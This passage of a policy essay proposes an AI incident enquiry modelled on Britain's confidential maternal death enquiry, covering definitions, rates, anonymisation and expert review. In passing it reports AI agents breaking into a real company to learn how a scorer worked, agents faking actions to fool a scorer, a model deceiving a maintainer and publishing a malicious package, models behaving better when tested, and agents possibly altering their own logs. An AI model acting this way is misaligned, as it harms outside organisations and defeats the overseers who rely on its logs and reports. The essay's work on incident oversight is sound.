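These definitions miss many cases like those already described. If a pharmacist catches the wrong methotrexate dose, no company has to report it anywhere, because nobody was harmed. California and New York do count one kind of event even if it harms nobody, when a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

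If the patient dies, the death still falls outside the American laws. They define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage, and a bad prescription does not count as a loss of control. In Europe, if the tool counts as a medical device, Article 73 of the AI Act covers only breaches of fundamental rights. The death goes through the separate reporting system for devices, so an enquiry that collected only AI Act reports would miss it.

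A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot is outside California's definition for the same reason. In Europe, a general chatbot is not usually classed as high-risk, so any duty to report the death would depend on Article 55 and on whether the chatbot had led to it "directly or indirectly". OpenAI disputes that its chatbot did so in Adam Raine's case.

The Hugging Face break-in injured no one. Lawyers could argue over whether it was serious harm to property under the European definition, or whether agents that faked actions to fool a scorer were deceiving their developer under California's. In the British test, Mythos 5 deceived a software maintainer, but the American definitions cover only deception of the developer. A government institute ran that test, and these duties fall on developers and providers.

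Vague wording adds to the difficulty, because the AI Act leaves many of the terms in its definition undefined or loosely described (DLA Piper, 2025). The European Commission's draft guidance gives examples of a malfunction, including misclassifications, sharp drops in accuracy and unexpected behaviour (Hunton, *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*).

Under Article 73, the provider must report once it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The company with the most to lose therefore makes the first judgement about cause, whereas in a maternal death enquiry the hospital reports the death and others determine the cause.

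In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes requiring developers to write a structured argument that a powerful AI system is safe for national security before releasing it. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would be an incident, reportable within 24 hours even if it did no harm. This would include near misses that the laws leave out. But a developer could reduce what it had to report by claiming less, and the scheme covers only publicly deployed systems, so a break-in during internal testing would not count.

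An AI enquiry could borrow more directly from the maternal definition. Companies and hospitals would report every death, grave injury or unauthorised entry into a real system where an AI system was involved in the events leading up to it, and assessors would determine the cause afterwards. An agent that breaks into a company on its own would be a direct case. The methotrexate death would be indirect, since the bottle was already wrong and the model made matters worse. The enquiry would also need a coincidental group, probably a large one, because many people who die will have used a popular chatbot that week to plan a meal or write an email. "Involved" would therefore need to mean something narrower than "used recently", such as a conversation about the illness or the method of suicide.

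### Incidents that never make the news

For now, most public knowledge of AI incidents comes from databases that depend heavily on the press. The OECD's monitor scans reputable news outlets. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public, and another collection, AIAAIC, defines an incident as something that has become public. Sidhu and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes but that nobody has applied any of them to every entry. This makes it hard to say what share of even the recorded incidents had a given cause.

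A database built from press reports would include failures that make the news, such as a teenager's death or a hacked company. It would probably miss a recruitment tool that turns down slightly too many applicants from one group, because no single applicant can see the pattern. It would have had no entry for Anthropic's January 2026 incident until Anthropic announced it. A jump in the number of entries may mean that there are more failures or that reporters have become interested in AI.

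Companies' automatic monitoring is incomplete too. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, had reported 38.3% of the incidents.

Investigators can find deaths that a maternity hospital failed to report by comparing its reports with the death register. No such register exists for AI failures. Death certificates have no box for AI involvement, and the company whose reporting needs checking usually holds the fullest record of what its model did. Coroners' reports, medical-device reports, insurance claims and the security logs of organisations that AI agents have attacked provide a partial substitute.

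Epidemiologists compare two incomplete lists of cases to estimate how many are missing from both. Suppose coroners know of 40 cases and companies report 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The companies have reported 30% of the coroners' cases. If they have also reported 30% of the cases the coroners don't know about, their 30 cases are 30% of the total. The total is then about 100, and about 42 cases are on neither list. This method assumes that the lists are independent. But companies often disclose what a journalist or a court is about to reveal anyway, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

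### Per user, per task or per hour

A rate also needs a denominator, the number of occasions on which the outcome could have happened. Suppose a company's serious incidents double in a year, while its users grow by a quarter, its agents' working hours double, and the tasks they complete quadruple. The incident rate has then risen by 60% per user, stayed level per agent-hour and halved per task. The company would presumably prefer to publish the rate per task, because it makes its safety record look best.

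The incident rate varies widely depending on which transcripts or test runs are counted. Anthropic found four incidents, or about one in 120 million of the transcripts it scanned and one in 2.3 million of those with signs of internet access. In its first search, limited to test runs that could have reached the internet, the rate was one in 47,000. In the British institute's test, with internet access on and safeguards off, it was about one run in 12. These rates are all correct, but they measure different risks, and only those based on narrower sets exclude transcripts in which a break-in was impossible.

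The right denominator depends on the harm. For prescribing errors, it would be the number of prescriptions on which a model gave advice. For agents that attack outside systems, agent-hours with internet access make more sense than the number of users, since one user may run a thousand agents. For suicides linked to chatbots, the number of users is a reasonable start, although the risk is surely concentrated among people who discuss suicide with a chatbot.

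Companies hold the figures, whichever ones the enquiry chooses. MBRRACE-UK gets its birth totals from public agencies, but its last data brief still slipped from early December into January because some 2024 birth statistics arrived late. An AI enquiry would have to require the same figures from every company each year, in a form fixed in advance, so that nobody could switch to a more flattering one.

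### One fault in a million copies

Copies of a model share its faults, so the number of cases in an AI incident depends on what an enquiry counts. The Hugging Face break-in would be about 700 cases if the enquiry counted agents, one if it counted victims, and perhaps two or three if it counted faults, including the impossible exercises.

The choice affects the statistics as well as the headline figure, because the intervals above assume that cases occur independently. Fifty independent incidents are compatible with an underlying average of about 37 to 66. If five faults each caused ten of the incidents, the enquiry has in effect observed five events, and the range widens to about 16 to 117.

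It makes sense to keep both counts. Each harmed person or organisation would be a case, as each woman is in the maternal enquiry, and assessors would label each case with the fault behind it. Counting cases measures the damage, and counting faults shows how many things need fixing. It will sometimes be difficult to decide whether two cases share a fault, particularly if the developer updated the model between them. It is just as difficult to decide when an incident is over. The European Commission's reporting template asks for an end date, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that this could mean the day the harm stopped or the day somebody repaired the system.

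### What a clean record can prove

Developers often have no serious incidents to report, but the true rate may still be above zero. If each use carries a risk *p*, the chance of getting through *n* independent uses without an incident is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After *n* uses with no incidents, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in *n*, at the usual 95% level of confidence.

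A system that passes 10,000 test runs without a failure could still fail 3 times in 10,000. If customers ran it a million times a day, that rate would produce 300 failures daily. Ruling out a risk as high as that of maternal death in Britain would take about 23,400 clean runs, and ruling out a risk of one in a million would take three million.

These figures are a best case for the developer. Ten thousand runs of the same exercise by the same model are hardly independent, and they reveal little about exercises that nobody thought to set. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test.

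The rule of three also assumes that monitoring would catch any incident. If it catches only a share *a* of them, the limit becomes 3 ÷ (*a* × *n*). Anthropic's first search found three in four cases, and at that rate the limit rises from 3 ÷ *n* to 4 ÷ *n*. If a monitor caught one incident in ten, the limit would be 30 ÷ *n*. For most AI systems in public use, nobody outside the company can estimate what share of incidents monitoring catches.

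## Removing names from the record, and what that hides

Once the Oxford team has found a death, it needs the fullest possible file, with nothing in it that shows an assessor who the woman was or who treated her. These aims conflict because the details that identify a hospital often help explain the death.

### From a named file to an anonymous one

The woman's notes reach Oxford with her name still on them, alongside the staff's accounts. Most deaths also lead to a post-mortem under a coroner or the Scottish equivalent, and the file includes that report. Lucas, then the programme's lead pathology assessor, put the share at 80% in 2017 in *The confidential enquiries into maternal deaths in the British Isles*. In MBRRACE-UK's separate reviews of babies' deaths, reviewers also receive the hospital's own review, according to its *Information for panel members*.

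The programme does not ask relatives for consent. According to MBRRACE-UK's *Service users*, it has special permission to use identifiable information because it could not ask every family in a country with over 720,000 births a year, but people may opt out. A data-flow diagram from MBRRACE-UK (2025) shows that staff in the Oxford office then remove the names. The office still knows which hospital each file came from, but the assessors do not.

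Assessors receive only cases from outside their own region or country, according to MBRRACE-UK's *Maternal assessors*. They sign a confidentiality agreement, disclose any conflicts of interest, and review at least 12 cases a year. Those who review babies' deaths cannot open a file until they have returned the confidentiality and conflict-of-interest forms, and can read it only on a secure online system.

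Redacted notes give assessors limited information about events that may be months or years old, as MNI-CORP's *Cause for Concern Guidance* acknowledges. (MNI-CORP is the formal name of the national programme that MBRRACE-UK runs.) Assessors cannot ring the ward to ask, for example, why nobody called a consultant.

The published report protects people mainly by pooling three years of deaths from each cause. MBRRACE-UK reports on maternal deaths only at national level and aims to do so within two years, according to its *Maternal, Newborn and Infant Clinical Outcome Review Programme* (2026). It promises families that its reports contain only anonymous information, but its published description of the process gives no rule for disguising individual stories.

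The 2026 report describes a woman who died from infection while her maternity service was short of midwives. A stranger could not identify her from that description, but her family or the midwife on duty might recognise the case at once because they already know the facts.

### What national lessons missed in Nottingham

On 24 June 2026 the midwife Donna Ockenden published the largest maternity inquiry in NHS history, a review of care at Nottingham University Hospitals NHS Trust, which runs the city's main hospitals. More than 160 reviewers examined over 2,500 families' cases, and more than 830 current and former staff took part, according to the review's *Final Report of the Independent Review* (2026). Barnes (2026) reported in the New Statesman article *Ockenden report reveals devastating maternity failures* that more than 500 mothers and babies had suffered potentially avoidable harm or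 death.

Most of the cases dated from 2012 to 2025, when MBRRACE-UK was running the national enquiry. A pregnant woman in Nottingham could have read all of its annual maternal reports without learning that her hospital was dangerous.

Removing names makes a bad hospital harder to identify, but maternal deaths are too rare to expose one even with its name attached. At the national rate, a hospital with 5,000 births a year would expect 1.9 deaths in three years. About one in eight such hospitals would have four or more by chance alone. A hospital with twice the normal risk would still have two deaths or fewer about a quarter of the time. MNI-CORP's guidance calls maternal death rates for single units "of no value" for finding units that cause concern.

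Babies' deaths are more common than mothers', and MBRRACE-UK names the hospitals when it reports them. It has compared rates between hospitals since 2013, according to *Nottingham maternity review published* (2026) by HQIP, the partnership that commissions the enquiry. If a trust's rate is more than 5% above the average for similar trusts three years running, MBRRACE-UK highlights this in its report to the trust and tells its funders. The trust does not have to respond formally.

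Nottingham had more direct warnings too. Two barristers, Coates-Walker and Mills (2026), write in *The Nottingham Ockenden report (2026)* that people at the trust had known about many of the problems since at least 2010, and that several internal and external reviews had raised them. The trust responded with reassurance. Publishing the hospital's name in the maternal enquiry would therefore probably not have stopped the harm. A small group of bereaved families eventually forced the Ockenden review.

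Because the reviewers knew which hospital they were examining, they could compare thousands of cases from the same wards and question the staff, which a confidential enquiry cannot do. They found that someone had deliberately deleted clinical records, and that the trust had destroyed the notes of two women who had died before the 25-year minimum retention period ended. An assessor with a redacted file could hardly tell a deleted page from poor record-keeping. The reviewers graded care on a scale borrowed from an earlier confidential enquiry, and every family will receive written feedback on its own case. Expert case review can evidently work when the hospital is named, at least when somebody has the power to obtain the files.

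A national investigation led by Baroness Valerie Amos reported the same month. Her team visited 12 trusts and heard from over 450 families and 9,000 staff, according to the National Maternity and Neonatal Investigation's *Independent Investigation into Maternity and Neonatal Services in England* (2026). HSJ's *Baroness Amos publishes initial maternity review report* explained that the visits were meant to find national problems, not to assess any trust's performance. Amos found the maternity system "too slow to learn and improve" and acknowledged that earlier reports had described many of the same problems. Barnes (2026), in *The Amos review tells us nothing we did not already know*, objected that families' voices were surprisingly lacking.

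In September, Marian Knight said that the enquiry's lessons apply to every unit and that the other maternity reviews had reached many of the same conclusions, according to NPEU. She is right about the overlap, since Ockenden and MBRRACE-UK both found that staff had not listened to women and had missed signs that the women were deteriorating. But the worst unit can easily agree with a message addressed to every unit and then ignore it. A family in Nottingham also can't tell from such a message that it applies to their hospital more than to most.

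The government has since moved further from confidentiality. Staff who refuse to give evidence to the reviews under way in Leeds and Sussex, or who deliberately withhold information, could face up to two years in prison, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Martha's Rule extended to all maternity services* (2026).

### When a file shows continuing danger

The maternal enquiry doesn't normally report back to hospitals, but it can warn one if a file suggests that patients are still at risk. One alarming case, a cluster from the same organisation, or a sudden rise in deaths or injuries can trigger a warning under HQIP's *Identification and Management of Cause for Concern in National Clinical Audits* (2019). Since the Oxford office knows where each file came from, it can notice a cluster that assessors reading single cases would miss.

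MBRRACE-UK first agrees the next step with HQIP. It then writes to the hospital's medical director to ask for assurance that the hospital knows about the incident and is reviewing it. If nobody replies within two weeks, it sends a reminder and copies in the chief executive. After two more weeks without a reply, it alerts HQIP, which takes the matter to the government and the regulator.

The general HQIP procedure, which also covers other medical audits, can take much longer. If everyone uses all the time allowed, the hospital takes 75 working days (15 weeks) to confirm that it will hold a review. HQIP and the programme can agree to skip steps in urgent cases.

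These rules work better on a hospital that ignores the letter than on one that sends a reassuring reply. MBRRACE-UK asks for assurance, and Nottingham's managers had offered that for years.

### What an AI file would contain

An AI enquiry would have one big advantage, because a computer can log almost everything an AI system does. Each part of a maternal death file has a rough equivalent:

| Maternal death file | AI incident file | What could reveal an identity or a secret |
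|---|---|---|
| Medical notes and charts | Prompts, outputs and any documents the model read | A user's private life, or a customer's business |
| Doctors' notes of their thinking | Reasoning traces | The model's recognisable style |
| Treatments given | Tool calls, with each command and its result, and messages between agents | Passwords, victims' addresses and working methods of attack |
| Drugs, doses and equipment | Model version, settings and the safeguards in force | A version that only one developer has |
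| Staff accounts | Who approved the task, saw the alerts, and stopped or restarted the system | Job titles and the structure of a team |
| Post-mortem and hospital review | The company's own investigation, including any replays | Research tools that only one company uses |

In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) consulted 23 experts on what to record when somebody attacks an AI agent. They suggest that their description of the agent could also help when the agent causes the incident. They would record what the agent was allowed to do and what it did, including the tools available and the tools it used. Comparing the two would have revealed the configuration error in Anthropic's incidents. They would also record the chain of delegation, meaning which person or agent asked for each piece of work.

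Reviewers could not learn from logs alone why OpenAI decided to restart its tests on 7 July, three days after the first warning. They would need an account from the people who made the decision.

### Keeping the file long enough

The NHS must keep maternity records for at least 25 years. The European Union's rules for high-risk AI systems, which it has postponed to 2027 and 2028, require logs to be kept for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that six months may run out before anyone recognises an attack that builds up slowly.

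Honest companies can find incidents late as well. Anthropic's January 2026 incident came to light in August, at least six months later, because the company still had the transcript. A company that deleted its logs at the six-month minimum could have lost the transcript before anyone noticed the incident.

Keeping every log for years would be a problem because, under European privacy law, organisations should hold no more personal data than they need. A sensible compromise would be to keep ordinary logs for a limited time, but preserve the relevant ones as soon as anyone suspects a serious incident. Organisations should also preserve the model in a form that investigators can run. METR had no such copy of the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

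An outside body should also receive its copy early. The Nottingham deletions show why people's handling of records needs oversight, and an AI agent may be able to alter its own logs. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend storing an agent's full context, meaning everything the model could read at the time, in a tamper-proof format. That would make later changes harder but would not reveal whether an agent had faked its actions before the system logged them, as some of OpenAI's agents did.

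### Users, trade secrets and working attacks

Removing a user's name from a long conversation with a chatbot does little to hide who they are. Someone who has written about a rare illness, a divorce and a child's school is still recognisable, and the former spouse, who never used the chatbot, may be too. An AI enquiry would need legal permission like MBRRACE-UK's, probably in several countries, to read such conversations without consent, and it could hardly quote them in its published reports.

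Developers would worry more about secrets, since the file might contain their hidden instructions to the model or reveal how they trained it. Pustozerova and colleagues note that such fears can lead organisations to report less. They also warn that an attacker could cause an incident so that the victim has to disclose something valuable in its report. To address these problems, they propose separating the evidence a company must record from the smaller part that others see.

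Security is also a reason to separate what assessors see from what is published. A post-mortem report is of little use to someone who wants to cause another death, but a transcript of a successful break-in may contain working instructions for repeating it. Assessors need those details to judge what happened, but the public usually does not.

Deleting a model's name from a transcript may not hide its developer from the assessors, because people who work with these models every day often recognise one from its phrasing. Conflicts of interest would also be more serious than in medicine. An obstetrician in Leeds gains nothing from a harsh verdict on a hospital in Nottingham, but an engineer at one AI company might gain from a harsh verdict on a rival. The declaration assessors sign would have to cover shares, former employers and job offers.

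### Counting the developers who fit

Pustozerova and colleagues recommend describing incidents using categories broad enough that each contains a fair number of reports, because rare combinations of details can identify a case. There are so few leading AI developers that almost any combination of details is rare.

The Hugging Face break-in is a good test of anonymisation because METR has described it in detail. If an enquiry had to publish the case without names, an editor might remove one detail after another. The table shows how many developers a reader who has followed the news would know to fit each version.

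| Published description | Developers known to fit | Practical lesson that remains |
|---|---|---|
| In a cybersecurity test, about 700 agents broke into a company that hosts AI models. They had shared messages, and most hoped to learn how an automated scorer worked. | 1 | Block messages between agents, explain the scoring, and check that exercises can be solved |
| In a cybersecurity test, agents that had shared messages broke into a real company, hoping to learn how a scorer worked. | 1 | Almost the same |
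| Agents facing a cybersecurity exercise with no proper solution broke into a real organisation's systems. | Probably 2 | Check that exercises can be solved |
| Agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into a real organisation's systems. | 4 | Isolate tests from the internet |
| An AI agent entered a computer system without permission. | Any company that makes agents | Supervise agents |

No row names OpenAI, but the first two descriptions fit no other developer. The third probably fits Anthropic too, because at least one of its exercises also seems to have been unsolvable. Google and Meta fit only if the description omits that detail, which also removes the most useful lesson. Even a list of four candidates gives little anonymity. Each company knows whether the incident was its own, so the three that weren't involved can each narrow the list to three, and a date or a rough size might then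 be enough to identify OpenAI.

An editor can keep far more detail in a maternity case than in an AI case without identifying the institution. If each hospital handled 5,000 births a year, about 145 hospitals would cover all UK births. Three yes-or-no details, such as whether a consultant was present, give eight combinations, and about 18 hospitals would share each one if they were spread evenly. With four AI developers, at least half of the combinations would be empty, and each developer might be the only one that fits its combination.

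Organisations that use AI are much easier to hide than leading developers. If a doctor's surgery repeated the methotrexate error, readers could not pick it out from thousands of others, even if they guessed whose model the surgery had used. So an AI enquiry could offer real anonymity to users, staff and most deployers, but should not promise it to leading developers.

Naming the company but not its staff might preserve much of the candour that secrecy is meant to encourage. METR interviewed nine OpenAI researchers even though their employer was known. But colleagues may still guess who approved a restart on a particular day, so legal protection for what staff disclose would matter more than hiding the company's name.

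### Delay, pooling, composite cases and closed reports

A delay of a few months gives organisations time to repair a weakness before criminals read about it. It does little to protect anonymity, because the same few developers will still fit the description next year. A two-year delay, which MBRRACE-UK allows, would be too long for AI because engineers would be reading about models their companies had already replaced.

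Pooling works well when many organisations contribute a few cases each. With four companies, each can subtract its own cases from the total. If a report counts nine incidents and one company had four, that company knows its three rivals had five between them. Pustozerova and colleagues add that someone could submit invented reports and use the published totals to work out a competitor's total.

Statisticians can add random noise to totals, a technique called differential privacy. The noise has to be large enough to hide whether any one contributor's cases are included. At a common setting of the method, hiding a company with four incidents would take noise with a standard deviation of √2 × 4, or nearly 6. A true total of 9 could easily appear as 3 or 15. National statistics can tolerate that much noise, but it would make a count of serious AI incidents useless.

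An editor could instead combine several incidents into one composite story. This hides individual companies fairly well and might suit a training course. But a composite is weak evidence, because the explanation for a failure often depends on the order of events, and nobody could check the story with a replay. It might join one company's unsolvable exercise to another's configuration error and suggest that together they caused a break-in, when no such incident took place.

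Closed circulation keeps the most detail. Developers and test-builders would receive a full report under a confidentiality agreement, and the public would get a shorter one. OpenAI and METR similarly agreed on a private report with many more quotations. The people who can fix the problem would learn about it, but they are also the most likely to recognise the company involved. The public would have to trust that someone was following up on the full report. In Nottingham, insiders knew about the problems for over a decade, so an outsider would need the power to ask each developer what it had changed.

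Producing two reports looks most promising. People who build and test AI systems would get a full report, and the public would get one within months that conceals individuals' identities and leaves out usable methods of attack. The public report could name the developer whenever a disguise would be easy to see through and would keep readers from learning the lesson.

### Warnings that cannot wait for the report

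In maternity care, an assessor only occasionally finds danger that is still present. With AI, the danger would usually still be present, because every copy of a model keeps the fault until the developer fixes it or withdraws the model. A letter asking for assurance would be too slow. If a system runs a million times a day and fails 3 times in 10,000, it will fail about 31,500 times during the 15 weeks that HQIP's full procedure can take.

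An AI enquiry would need to warn the developer as soon as an assessor spots such a fault, and require evidence of a repair within days. If none arrived, the enquiry would refer the case to a regulator and name the company. The central office would need to keep a private list linking each anonymous file to its developer, as Oxford does with hospitals, so that it could recognise when several cases involved the same continuing fault.

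It would also have to warn the victims. Fifteen outside systems installed the malicious package that Mythos 5 published, and their owners could not remove it until somebody told them it was there.

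## How a panel judges what could have gone differently

A pregnant woman over 40 had long-standing high blood pressure and had developed pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication, in her previous pregnancy. She stopped taking her tablets when she became pregnant again. Her blood pressure was high at her first appointment, but she waited five weeks to see a consultant, and the notes of that visit show no review of her history or medicines. After a caesarean she went home without a clear plan for controlling her blood pressure. Two weeks after the birth she died of a bleed in the brain.

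Her case appears in the maternal enquiry's report, *Saving Lives, Improving Mothers’ Care* (Felker, Patel and colleagues, 2025). The assessors compared her care with national guidance, which recommends that women with long-standing high blood pressure see a specialist before pregnancy. It also recommends a written plan after the birth, stating who will check the woman's blood pressure and how often. Assessors can also criticise care that broke no written rule. No national guideline gave high-risk women a fast route to a senior doctor in early pregnancy, so the panel recommended creating one.

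These judgements depend on the cause of death, which the panel may question. Another woman in the same report died after a road crash, and her post-mortem was only a CT scan. It showed bleeding around the brain but no skull fracture. The assessors thought the pathologist should have looked for a burst aneurysm, which could have caused the bleeding by itself.

### The people who read the file

In 2015, Nair and colleagues described a panel of seven or eight people: two midwives, two obstetricians, two pathologists and one or two anaesthetists, plus any other specialists the case needed. MBRRACE-UK now assigns one main assessor from each of these professions and may add a second if a particular issue comes up. Panels have become broader over time. Drife recalls that the official who founded the enquiry wanted midwives on it in 1952, but others overruled him.

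Professional bodies nominate the assessors after open applications. New assessors attend a training session and complete several cases with a mentor before they work alone, according to *A national cohort study and confidential enquiry to investigate ethnic disparities*. Assessors must also have practised recently. Under MBRRACE-UK's *Call for Anaesthetic & Intensive Care Assessors*, they are expected to review about 10–15 cases a year, unpaid, for a three-year term that can be renewed once.

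Assessors read each case separately, and the chapter's writing group later settles the final grade. In the sister enquiry into babies' deaths, panel members receive the notes three or four weeks before they meet. One member presents each case, then the panel discusses it and records its agreed verdict on a single form. MBRRACE-UK collates these forms, but it does not appear to have published how often assessors disagreed before the discussion.

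### Which women the 61% describes

The best-known result of the 2026 report is that better care might have changed the outcome for 61% of the women. *MBRRACE 2026*, an article for the Maternal Mental Health Alliance (Creaby-Attwood, 2026), applies the figure to "the women and birthing people who died". The article also says that the report looks at 252 women, so a reader might take the figure to mean 61% of those 252.

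The group is probably different. Each year the enquiry covers certain causes of death and grades the care of women who died from them, if their notes are good enough for a full review. According to the abstract of MBRRACE-UK's *Saving lives, improving mothers’ care* (2026), the latest chapters cover haemorrhage, infection, amniotic fluid embolism (a rare and sudden collapse around the time of birth), neurological conditions, and general medical and surgical disorders. If the 61% follows the same rules as the 2025 figure, it includes Irish deaths and deaths up to a year after pregnancy. It leaves out suicides, deaths from heart disease and most deaths from blood clots, which the enquiry covers in other years.

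The equivalent figure in 2025 was 45%, but the chapters that year covered heart disease, high blood pressure, mental health, accidents and homicide. Maternity staff have fewer chances to prevent a car crash than a death from bleeding on a labour ward, so the change from 2025 to 2026 doesn't show that care suddenly got worse. The fair comparison for 2026 is with 2023, when the enquiry last covered the same causes.

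### What "may have made a difference" leaves open

The highest grade of concern does not mean that better care would have saved the woman. Suppose assessors give this grade in 61 of 100 deaths. The published figure would be 61% whatever chance of survival better care would have given those women. Better care would have saved about six of them if that chance was 10% for each woman, and about 43 if it was 70%.

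The number of deaths a panel judges preventable depends heavily on how the question is worded, and asking only whether care "may" have mattered will produce a large number. Hayward and Hofer (2001), in *Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors*, asked 14 doctors to review 111 deaths in American veterans' hospitals. The doctors' ratings implied that about 23% were at least possibly preventable, and 6% probably or definitely so. After accounting for how ill the patients already were, Hayward and Hofer estimated that only 0.5% would have lived another three months in good cognitive health with the best care. That last figure does not apply to maternal deaths, because most women who die in pregnancy are far younger and healthier than those patients were.

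An AI enquiry should therefore ask assessors for a rough probability as well as a grade, so that readers can tell a slim chance from a near certainty.

### Hindsight and disagreement

Reviewers also judge care more harshly when they know it ended badly. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) tested this in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*. They gave 112 anaesthetists descriptions of 21 cases. Each case had two versions with identical care, but the patient's injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The share of reviewers who called the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent.

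Every assessor of a maternal death knows how the case ended. Written guidelines offer some protection against hindsight, because the notes usually show whether staff gave an antibiotic within the recommended hour. The guidelines help less in judging whether giving it sooner would have saved the woman.

Individual reviewers also disagree a great deal. Hayward and Hofer found that when one doctor thought a death was probably or definitely preventable, the next was about as likely to call it definitely not preventable (18%) as to agree (16%). Using several assessors helps. If the scores of any two assessors have a correlation of 0.3, the average score of a panel of eight would have a correlation with the average of another such panel of:

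(8 × 0.3) ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.3) = 0.77

The formula applies only when assessors reach their views independently, and they no longer do once a colleague has presented the case. They should record their grades before the meeting, and the enquiry should publish how far apart the grades were. Adding assessors does not reduce hindsight bias, because all of them know the outcome.

### Comparing bad outcomes with better ones

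An enquiry that studies only deaths can't show whether the faults it finds are less common when women survive. In *Towards optimising local reviews of severe incidents in maternity care*, Shah, Kemp and colleagues (2016) asked outside assessors to grade the care of 33 women who survived severe complications, mostly heavy bleeding. The 2025 report includes another group of 33 women who survived.

| Grade | Women who died, 2021–23 (263) | Survivors in Shah and colleagues' study (33) | Women from the most and least deprived areas, 2023 (33) |
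|---|---|---|---|
| Good care | 21% | 15% | 36% |
| Better care would not have changed the outcome | 34% | 52% | 33% |
| Better care might have changed the outcome | 45% | 33% | 30% |

Assessors found something to improve in the care of 79% of the women who died and 85% of the survivors studied by Shah and colleagues. Faults are therefore common even when the woman lives, and finding one in a dead woman's notes is weak evidence that it caused her death. The figures don't show that the survivors had worse care, because the two groups had different illnesses and the group of survivors is small.

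The third group came from a comparison in the 2025 report. The enquiry used its records of babies' deaths to choose women from the most deprived areas. It matched them by region, ethnic group and age with women from the least deprived areas, found in the same records and in birth registers. Assessors noticed, for instance, that maternity notes seldom recorded housing or money problems, and that only some areas offered help such as travel vouchers. However, Felker and colleagues published the grades for all 33 women together, so readers cannot see whether care was worse for women from the most deprived areas. The design also could not show which faults make a death more likely, because it compares the most and least deprived areas.

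MBRRACE-UK used a similar design to study the deaths of Black and White women's babies. It planned to report known problems mainly where they differed between the two groups. This stops a fault that is common everywhere from looking like an explanation for the difference.

Comparison cases would be much easier to find in AI. Where one agent attacked a real company during an unsolvable exercise, others may have faced the same exercise and given up, and their transcripts would be in the same logs. The enquiry could give assessors a mix of both kinds of transcript, each cut off before the ending, and ask them to judge the developer's precautions. This would remove much of the hindsight that a maternal panel can't avoid, at least until a case became famous.

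### Whether outsiders see more than insiders

Hospitals' own reviews are often poor. Cross-Sudworth and colleagues found that few of them involved an outsider or analysed root causes systematically, and that a single person had conducted 18% of the reviews they could read. Hospitals had reviewed 93% of deaths in maternity units but only 67% of those in emergency departments. None of the eight reviews of deaths related to mental health listed all three of an obstetrician, a midwife and a psychiatric specialist.

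These figures show that insiders often do the job badly. We can only tell whether outsiders do it better if both review the same cases, as they did in Shah and colleagues' study of six English maternity units. Five outside assessors read each woman's notes, and the researchers compared their findings with the hospital's own.

The outsiders identified 11 women for whom better care might have changed the outcome. Hospitals had spotted those improvements in only four of the 11 cases. The outsiders also suggested a different clinical approach in 16 cases, something the hospitals never did. In one case a woman's womb turned inside out after the birth. The hospital decided that staff had done everything properly and wrote no formal report. The outsiders found that nobody had planned her pain relief, even though she could not have the usual injection in the back, and that the lack of a plan had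 delayed the labour.

In seven cases, insiders mentioned local conditions, such as staff handling two emergencies at once or a lack of space for resuscitation. The outsiders, who had only the medical notes, mentioned none. The full maternal enquiry reduces this problem by asking the staff involved for their accounts, which Felker and colleagues call essential for understanding local pressures. The 2026 case in which a ward was short of midwives shows that a distant panel can identify such pressures when the file includes them.

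The study does not prove that the external assessors found more faults because they were outsiders. They came from three professions, had all taken the same training and followed a standard format. Most of the local reviews had none of these advantages, and hospitals had not formally reviewed five of the 33 cases. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of an outside view from that of a mixed team. They also had no way to check which findings were right, and a longer list of faults may contain more false ones.

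Cross-Sudworth and colleagues cite an American comparison of 31 maternal deaths with a similar result. Outside reviewers with anonymised files found more preventable faults in the health system, as opposed to patient factors, than local reviewers did. In Shah and colleagues' study, some assessors who had also worked on local reviews said that knowing the people involved had influenced them.

External review cost about £2,100 a case. Each assessor needed three hours, and office staff spent 17 hours obtaining, copying and anonymising the records.

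The AI investigations of 2026 had a similar division. Anthropic's staff could run experiments on their own models, while METR reviewed OpenAI's incident from outside but could not rerun the main model. An AI panel would want the company's own investigation in the file and the power to ask the company's staff for further experiments.

### Judging a developer without a rulebook

An obstetrician can look up how often staff should have checked a woman's blood pressure. An assessor judging OpenAI's decision to restart its tests on 7 July would have much less to consult, because no widely accepted guideline appears to set out how long a developer should pause after its agents gain administrator access, or what it should check before restarting.

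Assessors could use some existing standards. Ordinary computer security requires organisations to check that an isolated system is isolated, which would have caught Anthropic's configuration error. Developers also publish their own safety policies, but grading each company against its own policy would favour those that promised least. Grading companies against common practice would excuse common mistakes. For example, at least two of the organisations involved in the 2026 incidents had set exercises that agents could not solve within the rules, which is not good practice just because more than one organisation did it.

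It can also be unclear whose conduct the panel is grading. The British institute's testers thought a model trained to behave well hardly needed to be told to leave real people alone. An assessor might criticise the testers' instructions, the developer's training or both. In the methotrexate case, an assessor might also criticise the doctor who signed the prescription. Grading each organisation separately would be clearer than giving the whole incident one grade.

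The lack of standards makes hindsight more dangerous, because an assessor without a guideline has to ask what a sensible person would have done. Drife recalls that critics of the maternal enquiry made a similar complaint, objecting to its reliance on expert opinion instead of randomised trials. He replies that some fatal conditions are too rare for a trial of adequate size. The enquiry also began decades before NICE, the national body whose guidelines its assessors now use. An AI panel could likewise start without guidelines, and it should mark whether each criticism rests on an existing standard or on the panel's own opinion. An opinion that keeps recurring is a good candidate for a new standard.

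### Running the incident again

A panel reviewing a maternal death cannot know whether an earlier antibiotic would have saved the woman. AI investigators can sometimes come close to answering this kind of question about an AI failure by using a replay, as the UK AI Security Institute did with Mythos 5.

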